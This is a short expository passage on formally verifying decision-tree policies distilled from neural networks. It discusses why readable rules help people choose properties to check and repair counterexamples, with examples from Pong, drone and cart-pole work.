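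A solver can check a tree that people can't read. It would give the same answer if every feature had a meaningless label, and the rules can be too long for a person to read, such as 1,800 tests for each drone. A team that only wants to establish that a stated property holds can therefore use an unreadable tree. It could also verify the network itself where that is feasible, and then it would not need to show that the tree copies the network faithfully.

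Readable rules are more useful before the proof, when people decide which properties to check. Someone who sees the opponent's height in a Pong program may ask whether that value can change the paddle's direction. A solver can then look for two states that differ only in the opponent's height but lead to different actions. Software could run the same query for every feature without anyone reading the rules, but a person who knows Pong would still have to recognise which results are faults.

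Reading the rules can also help people repair them. Bastani and colleagues examined their counterexample by hand, saw which action was wrong and added a single test. König and colleagues left the repair to further training, which doesn't require anyone to read the rules but can change the tree's behaviour elsewhere, as the lower cart-pole rewards show. After either repair, the team has to run the proof again, because the earlier one applied to different rules.
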